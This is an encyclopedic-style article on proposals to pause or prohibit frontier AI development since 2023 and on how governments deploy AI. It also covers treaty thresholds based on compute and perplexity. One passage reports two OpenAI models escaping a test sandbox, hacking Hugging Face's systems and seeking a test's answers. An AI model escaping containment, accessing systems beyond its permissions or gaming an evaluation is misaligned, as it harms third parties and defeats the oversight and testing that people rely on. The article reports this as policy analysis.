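# Proposals for a global AI moratorium and the question of where governments should stop deploying AI

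## The 2023 calls for a pause and what government use of AI means

A moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) halts some part of its development or use until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Governments could impose a halt on developers, but they also use AI themselves in benefits offices, hospitals, police forces and armies, where they must decide which tasks to leave to people. A government could restrict either AI development or its own use of AI without restricting the other. For example, it could forbid the training of stronger models and still let existing ones settle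 benefit claims.

### The letter of March 2023

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to begin immediately, last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. These protocols were to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted developers to step back from a race towards ever larger models and work instead on making existing ones more accurate, transparent and reliable. They also asked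 policymakers for a longer list of measures, including new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

The signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows. They replied that this point had come. They listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for holding back a technology.

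The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March in response to critics, addressed two practical questions that the request had left open. The first was how to tell whether a system would be "more powerful than GPT-4" before it existed. The institute proposed using the total amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. The second was whether the pause would cover the use of systems already on the market. It would not, so an agency that had bought access to GPT-4 could have kept using it for any purpose throughout the six months.

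Critics also asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, but conceded in the same document that building the regulators and audits it wanted would take longer. The short length made the pause tolerable to competing companies, but also meant it would end with most of this work undone. The institute hoped a pause would build the political will to do the rest.

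The letter's page is dated 22 March 2023, but press coverage began on 28 and 29 March, after someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Pranksters had added some people's names without their knowledge, and the Future of Life Institute had to tighten its checks. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the number of signatories above 30,000 by the end of the six months. The page now shows 31,810, so nearly all of them signed in that period.

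No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. He thought the letter had been a great success at this, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) likewise credited the letter with making it respectable to fear AI openly, and mentioned it alongside the safety commitments that the White House had obtained from technology companies and a British summit planned for that November. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 and its rivals were also alarming people. The investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the letter had done harm because its authors had lost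 credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do.

### A longer halt, and a statement that asked for none

In the same week, TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years trying to persuade the industry that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He thought the letter asked for far too little. He argued that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Most engineering proceeds by trial and correction, but he warned that people who get this wrong on the first attempt will not be alive to try again.

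He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power allowed for any training run. The cap would fall over the years, because better methods let developers train more capable models on the same hardware. He wanted states to enforce the halt even against countries outside the agreement, by bombing a data centre if necessary, and to accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so.

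Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, argued mostly about that last demand. Several defended it as what treating AI like nuclear proliferation would involve in practice. Others answered that its merit depended entirely on the probability of disaster. One commenter said the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent but is "absolutely insane" for someone who, like the commenter, puts it below 20 percent. The disagreement over enforcement was therefore largely about the odds, which no experiment had settled.

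Two months later, a much broader group signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement did not call for a halt or any other specific measure, so the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it and continue training models, which they did. The Center's web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, explains that the aim was to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their concern.

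### Terms for a halt and for what it stops

People in this debate use the words for a halt loosely, which hides real differences in what they want. A *pause* here means a short halt, usually voluntary and of fixed length. A *moratorium* is an imposed or agreed halt that lasts until a set date or until the parties meet a stated test, the exit condition. A *prohibition* has no planned end, although a legislature can always change the law behind it. On these definitions, the March letter asked for a pause, with a moratorium as a fallback. Yudkowsky called his proposal a moratorium, but it had no end date or exit condition, so it was in substance a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite mismatch. It calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but this is a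 moratorium with two exit conditions: broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, and strong public support for it.

Anyone calling for a halt must also say which activity should stop. *Training* is running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. A threshold like the institute's would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Release* is making the model available to others, by selling access or by publishing the trained numbers for anyone to download. *Deployment* is using a system on real cases. A company may train a model over several months and release it on a single day, and a welfare agency may deploy it a year later to sort incoming claims.

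Governments can intervene at any of these stages. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the March letter, pointed out to Axios that Chinese regulators already required approval before companies could offer chatbots to the public. He took this as proof that a state can slow releases when it wants to. A ministry that decides where to stop automating its own work is making a choice about deployment. It can make that choice separately for each task, without a treaty or any laboratory's agreement.

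### Four kinds of government use

Government uses of AI fall roughly into four kinds, according to what the system's output does to people outside the office.

Office assistance helps staff with tasks such as drafting, searching and summarising. South Korea has a system that drafts requests for proposals, which agencies use to invite bids from suppliers, and checks them against procurement rules. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), the system cut the time officials spend preparing these documents by 70 percent. An official still reads the draft and is responsible for it.

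When governments use AI in public services, citizens interact with the system directly. Askur, a chatbot on Iceland's central government website, gives people information and helps them complete transactions. The OECD reports that it handles 90 percent of citizens' correspondence. A wrong answer can make someone miss a deadline, though the person can usually ask again or call an office.

The stakes are higher when AI output affects whether a particular person receives a benefit, gets a visa or is visited by an investigator. The Washington think tank Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that 17 of the AI uses reported by the US Social Security Administration, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing. A decision about an individual is an *automated decision* when a computer system makes or largely determines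 it, and it is solely automated when no person takes a meaningful part.

Governments change their minds about how much a machine must contribute before a decision counts as automated. In 2024 US agencies had to flag any system that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. The following year the Trump administration narrowed the test to systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Among the uses Brookings could match across both years, 32 had lost their flag, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. The 32 include software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The wording of the test had changed, but the software may have worked exactly as before.

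The use of force includes military targeting, armed policing and the planning behind them. Brookings mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the attack on Venezuela in which it captured Nicolás Maduro; the department had access through its contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. A model can be used in such an operation without choosing a target, for instance to summarize intelligence reports. This category therefore also ranges from something close to office work to weapons that select whom to strike.

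These kinds of government use overlap. An AI-written summary that a caseworker reads before refusing a claim is nominally office assistance, but if the caseworker never opens the underlying file, the summary largely determines the decision. In 42 percent of OECD countries, governments already use generative AI, which produces text or images, to write reports or summaries that inform decisions.

### How far deployment had gone by 2026

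The OECD found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in government. Thirty-one (86 percent) used it in internal processes and 27 (75 percent) in public services, but only 13 (36 percent) used it in making policy, where the OECD considers the stakes higher and the judgements more open to dispute. No member bans generative AI from government, although some block particular products such as the Chinese model DeepSeek. Only 14 of the 36 require a risk assessment before a system goes live. The figures are from 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States, which did not take part, so they are probably too low for the end of 2026.

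The US federal inventory that the White House budget office published on 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The larger number includes projects that have not started running and others, about 9 percent, that agencies have already retired, FedScoop explains. Global Government Forum reports growth of 105 percent in a year and Brookings reports 69 percent, because they use different totals for 2024. The 445 uses that agencies labelled high-impact are more telling about where the limits lie. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some of the information on risk controls that the budget office requires. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report to the inventory, which leaves most military uses of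 AI out of the public count.

Individual officials have also taken up AI. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), a release from a US technology-policy think tank, reports on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. More than 70 percent use AI, while 18 percent think their governments use it effectively. Google sponsored the survey. A person who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts as a user, so the result shows how common the tools are but little about which decisions officials leave to them.

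The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its Cabinet committed to moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers and directors general will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt it. The Cabinet did not say whether it would measure half by services, transactions or decisions, and it named no task that must stay with a person. It did promise to proceed in phases and to measure performance and impact. The Dubai Media Office reported that in May the Cabinet approved a training programme for 80,000 federal employees and a first list of services, grouped into those for citizens,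 residents, businesses and the general public. The list does not separate renewing a document from refusing one, the distinction that matters most to the applicant.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter and Yudkowsky his essay. In May the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. The six months named in the letter ran out in September without a pause, and in November the British government held its summit on frontier AI. In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI but kept the inventories of government use, and the Future of Life Institute issued its statement on superintelligence. In April 2026 the Emirates set their target. On 4 June Anthropic raised the idea of a pause again, which the Internet Governance Project scorned in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by late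 July US export controls had taken two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, and researchers at the laboratories had asked Washington to back international tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI said it stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In late November, Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*, seventeen partners joined the Emirati programme. By early December no government had imposed the moratorium that the signatories of 2023 had asked for.

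## Deciding what a halt should cover: training, release or use

A halt on training leaves every existing model in service. A halt on release keeps new models from customers, though the company that built them can still run them internally. Only a halt on use requires a public body to change what it does with software it already has.

Five texts have dominated the debate since 2023, and they address different stages. The first was the open letter of March 2023. In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later, with more than 800 signatories according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*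 (2026) in July 2026. On 29 September a coalition of civil-society organisations called for a global moratorium on frontier AI in a joint statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

Suppose a benefits office sorts incoming claims with an existing general-purpose model that it buys as a service from a large AI company. The last column of the table shows what would change at the office the day after each group of signatories' demands took effect.

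| Text | What would stop | Who must act | When the halt ends | The benefits office next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if the laboratories fail to | After six months or more | Nothing changes |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments agree to forbid | Governments, by the end of 2026 | No planned end | Nothing changes unless the agreed list covers something the office does |
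| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | On broad scientific consensus about safety and strong public support | Nothing changes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | The US government, working with other countries | There is no halt to end | Nothing changes |
| Civil-society statement, September 2026 | Development, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Governments, companies and investors | When five conditions hold | The supplier withdraws the model, if it counts as frontier AI |

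### Stopping at training, release or development

A training pause would disrupt little outside a handful of laboratories. The Future of Life Institute presented this as a strength in 2023, telling critics that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Inspectors would have few sites to watch. No hospital or ministry would lose a tool, but the pause would also leave faulty systems in service.

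A halt on release would spare research and keep untested models away from the public, but it would not cover the damage models can do before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet through an unknown software flaw, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One of the two was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a halt on release would not have applied to it.

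Withdrawing a model already on the market affects users soonest. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks the same summer, any office that depended on them would have had to switch supplier or go back to working by hand.

The Statement on Superintelligence covers *development*, which includes the research and experiments that come before a large training run. One of its two conditions for lifting the halt is a scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Its limit depends on what a system can do, whereas the institute's 2023 proposal was to measure the computation that goes into it. A limit on ability fits the worry better but is harder to apply, because a laboratory may not know in advance which project will produce a system that outperforms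 people at nearly everything.

The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or who should judge whether the two conditions hold. Stuart Russell, a signatory and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. On his reading, it resembles a licensing rule that lets a company proceed if it can show its work is safe. Either way, the benefits office keeps its model, because the signatories were concerned with building a future system and made no demand about the use of present ones.

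### Forbidding particular uses and behaviours

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It defines a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It does not seek to limit the general pace of development. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

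A limit on *use* restricts whoever operates the system, which may be a government. The organisers' examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, scoring citizens on their social conduct, and letting people believe that a chatbot is human. A limit on *behaviour* mostly restricts the developer. Examples include systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately once human control is lost. The organisers endorse none of these examples. They want scientists and diplomats to decide the list, national regulators to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

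Two of the examples could apply to a benefits office. If it ran a chatbot for claimants, it would have to tell them that they were talking to a machine. A ban on social scoring might also cover a fraud score based on people's conduct in unrelated parts of their lives, depending on how the treaty defined social scoring.

In the first six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up at every one: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and the safety of children. They take this as a sign that countries may be converging on what is unacceptable. A wrongly refused pension or visa is not among the six. This is unsurprising, because the organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree,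 and states have less reason to make treaties about how they run their own welfare offices.

In September 2026, three months before the deadline, leaders of 22 countries and institutions, including Spain, Canada and the European Commission, were still calling for human supervision of AI and common standards among UN members (El Pregonero, *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates was among them, five months after its Cabinet had committed half of the federal government's services to AI that acts on its own. The two positions are compatible only if supervision can mean something looser than a person approving each decision. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions. By then, the organisers of the red lines campaign had put the danger of recursive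 self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design their own successors, ahead of the rest. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which they issued with a partner organisation, urges governments to limit it.

### Building the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* also focuses mainly on recursive self-improvement. Its signatories, 1,171 at first and soon more than 1,200, work for the companies whose progress worries them. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stressed that the signatories were asking for preparations to coordinate, not for a change in the pace of development now.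 He thought this distinction allowed so many people to sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. About 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reprints, though senior researchers were more likely to do so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, thought the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

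The laboratories and the lawmakers have each looked to the other to act. No company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which is why the employees appealed to Washington. In an early September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves. Later that month, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

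In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues instead that the United States should pause research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. They disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices, whereas Lifland expects this to require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would allow.

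### The civil-society statement of September 2026

More than 60 organisations and experts backed the statement of 29 September, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, and the environment. Of the five groups of signatories, only they demanded that deployment of a whole class of models stop immediately, so their wording matters most to a public body.

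One definition of frontier AI covers "advanced or autonomous" models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm" to people. It sets no computing-power threshold and lists no products. A leading general-purpose model almost certainly falls within it. A simple statistical formula that scores claims is harder to classify. It is not advanced, but an agency may let it act without human involvement, and it can harm many claimants at once.

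The signatories ask governments to impose a moratorium on "development, financing and sale" and begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They ask companies to stop "development, deployment and sale" immediately and cooperate with regulators, and investors to pause their funding and press the companies they own to comply. The demand on companies covers deployment but the demand on governments does not, and this affects the benefits office. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier turns it off and the office loses it the next morning. But if the office runs an openly published model on its own machines, no supplier can turn it off, and the moratorium asked of governments would not forbid the office to keep using it. The statement's opening call for a halt to development, deployment and sale suggests that the office should stop. Anyone turning the text into law would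 have to decide whether such use may continue, and how claims get paid in the first weeks if it may not and the office no longer has the staff to do the work by hand.

The moratorium would remain until five conditions hold:

- Independent assessors certify advanced and autonomous models before release, against internationally agreed standards on safety and human rights. Certification covers containment and shutdown.
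- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must look for and prevent harm to people and the environment, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
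- Governments put strict controls on the deployment of AI in critical sectors, such as health and finance.

The first four conditions concern the companies and the models they build. The fifth concerns where anyone may use AI. Because it refers to "AI" rather than "frontier AI", it could cover older and simpler systems that the moratorium leaves alone. Its controls would also outlast the moratorium, because they would have to be in place before companies could resume frontier development. If a country counted social security as a critical sector, the benefits office would lose its frontier model on the first day of the moratorium and then face strict controls on whatever replaced it.

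The drawback of making this an exit condition is that rules for hospitals and banks take years to write and don't make a new frontier model easier to control. A government that wanted such rules could adopt them now, without stopping any laboratory. The signatories' answer is that technology companies have fought to block binding regulation, and a moratorium that ends only when the rules exist would give those companies a reason to stop.

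### Whether a pause on training concerns a government office at all

Government officials might see the 2023 calls for a halt as irrelevant, a chance to catch up, a standard worth adopting, or a distraction.

The pause itself exempted products already on the market, which is the argument for treating the proposal as irrelevant to deployment. But the signatories also asked for regulators, audits and liability, which would affect systems in use. *Policymaking in the Pause*, a paper the institute published in April 2023, sets out these requests in seven recommendations. It recommends that governments require independent audits and certification for certain AI systems, regulate access to large amounts of computing power, set up capable national agencies, and establish liability for harm that AI causes. It also recommends that they act to prevent and trace leaks of trained models, pay for more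 safety research, and develop standards for identifying AI-generated content.

The recommendation on audits applies to much more than frontier models. The institute gave credit scoring, which could discriminate against an ethnic group, as one example of a system that clearly affects people's welfare. A model that ranks benefit claimants by risk of fraud raises the same problem. But the institute mostly addressed governments as regulators of companies, and offered little help to a permanent secretary deciding which of the ministry's own tasks to automate.

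Others value a pause for the time it gives institutions. The 2023 signatories wanted to "give society a chance to adapt", and the laboratory employees of 2026 spoke of gaining time to strengthen oversight. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a precedent in genetics. Scientists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar prohibited certain experiments and drew up rules for carrying out others. Replacing models less often would also help agencies, because if an agency spends six months testing a model and the supplier replaces it in the seventh, much of the work is wasted.

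Slowing research does not ensure that agencies use the extra time, however, and it could even speed up deployment. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move computing power from research on stronger models to other work, including serving customers. In their illustration, the share for such research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on this research from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. During that year the companies would have far more capacity to sell, and governments are large customers. A benefits office might have more time before the next generation of models arrives, but also face lower prices and more pressure to use the current one. A government that wants time to adapt would need to limit its own purchases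 as well.

A third option is to apply the letter's standard of proof without adopting the pause it demanded. The Future of Life Institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that this confidence "must be well justified and increase with the magnitude" of the potential effects. The same reasoning can apply to systems that are neither new nor very capable. An office could require little evidence before staff use a tool to tidy letters, and much more before a tool is allowed to stop a family's income. Most governments the OECD surveyed do not require even a risk assessment before a system is deployed.

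The letter's standard was written for effects on the whole of society, so it needs some adjustment for a benefits system, which may ruin a few hundred people with little effect on that scale. Magnitude has to include how badly each person may suffer as well as how many people the system affects. Averages can also mislead, because a system that pays most claimants faster has a positive effect overall even if it wrongly cuts off disabled claimants. The letter's other test, that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", is too strict for an office whose human staff also make mistakes. It is fairer to compare the system with the office's present error rate and with how easily people can get errors corrected.

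Some campaigners have since addressed the two subjects together. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration open for public signature, repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence and adds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It also asks that people have the authority and capacity to override such systems. Those principles would apply to a caseworker's software as much as to a laboratory's next model, though they do not specify which decisions to delegate.

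### The charge that a pause neglects present harms

The sharpest criticism of the letter in 2023 came from researchers it cited. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, as evidence that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds overshadowed them. They were concerned about harms that people and companies were already causing: exploited workers, data taken without consent, synthetic text and images that reproduce prejudice, and power concentrated in a few firms. They wanted laws that force companies to document and disclose their training data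 and models, and that hold the builders responsible for the results. They also argued that companies should build machines that suit people, rather than expect society to adapt to whatever a few companies choose to release.

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the signatories had picked the speculative version of each danger over the real one. The signatories warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought people relying on tools that give wrong answers was the more immediate problem. The signatories also warned of AI taking every job, when, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, companies were already using it to shift power away from workers. The two also doubted that a halt on training could work, because language models cost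 far less to build than nuclear weapons and the knowledge was already widespread. They preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, through product safety and consumer protection rules for each application, since the harms of a search engine differ from those of a medical tool.

The Future of Life Institute answered that it also took present harms seriously, including discrimination, misinformation, damage to jobs and the concentration of economic power. It pointed out that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against these harms, and wrote that the two kinds of problem were not "mutually exclusive challenges".

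AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* records that civil-society participants at the British government's summit on frontier AI in November 2023 asked for regulation of well-established harms first, including those from automated systems that determine access to social benefits. In February 2025 another coalition, in *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system*, called future existential risks "a distraction" from damage that AI was already doing, including in public services.

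Some evidence suggests that warnings about catastrophic AI risks do not crowd out public concern about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks worried more about catastrophe, but no less about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained their greater concern. The study measured public opinion, so it does not rule out that a legislature with limited time might pass a law on frontier models and leave welfare algorithms for later.

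By 2026 many of the critics no longer saw a need to choose between addressing AI's present harms and its future ones. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, told readers in its *Statement* (2026) to distrust the industry's leaders but to believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. The group wanted strict regulation to address both kinds of harm. The coalition of 29 September likewise mentioned the existential threat alongside mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs, and demanded a moratorium that covers deployment.

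The narrower part of the criticism still holds, since a halt on training does not help someone whom an existing system has wronged, and that system may be too simple for any frontier rule to cover. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, which did not require a frontier model.

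## Designing a global halt: threshold, checks, exemptions and end

To halt frontier training worldwide, governments would have to agree on the largest training run they still allow, how to check on each other, which AI to exempt, and what ends the halt. Public calls for a halt leave most of this open. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty article by article for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. They describe its numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for it does not exist. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a looser arrangement of shared limits, which companies would pass one at a time as their safeguards improve.

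### Threshold: how large a training run to allow

Training compute is the usual measure because a developer can work it out before a run begins. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

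training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would forbid this run, while a limit of 10^26 would allow even a run five times as large. The European Union's AI Act already uses the 10^25 figure to trigger safety duties, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only those active parameters.

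A fixed limit gets weaker every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. A model that exceeds the looser limit now would then fit under the stricter one. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, the parties would have to cut it by two-thirds every year, and even that assumes steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

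The MIRI draft sets its limits low:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, takes place under monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The example run is 18 times over the ban. Some models that were only near the frontier in 2025 also exceed it, though by less, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think overshooting could be irreversible. But even these limits would not hold for long by themselves. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, training that now needs 10^24 FLOP will need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and so escape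 monitoring altogether. The draft therefore also forbids research into better ways of training general models. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep a compute limit meaningful.

### Perplexity as an alternative measure

OpenAI's chief scientist would measure the model's pretraining loss instead of the computation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. This loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential. A log-perplexity of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

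Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern models can do comes from getting better at this kind of prediction, whatever other methods developers add later. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit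 should be.

A limit on perplexity is attractive because, unlike a compute limit, it does not weaken as developers find more efficient methods. Such methods lower a model's loss, so the model reaches the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

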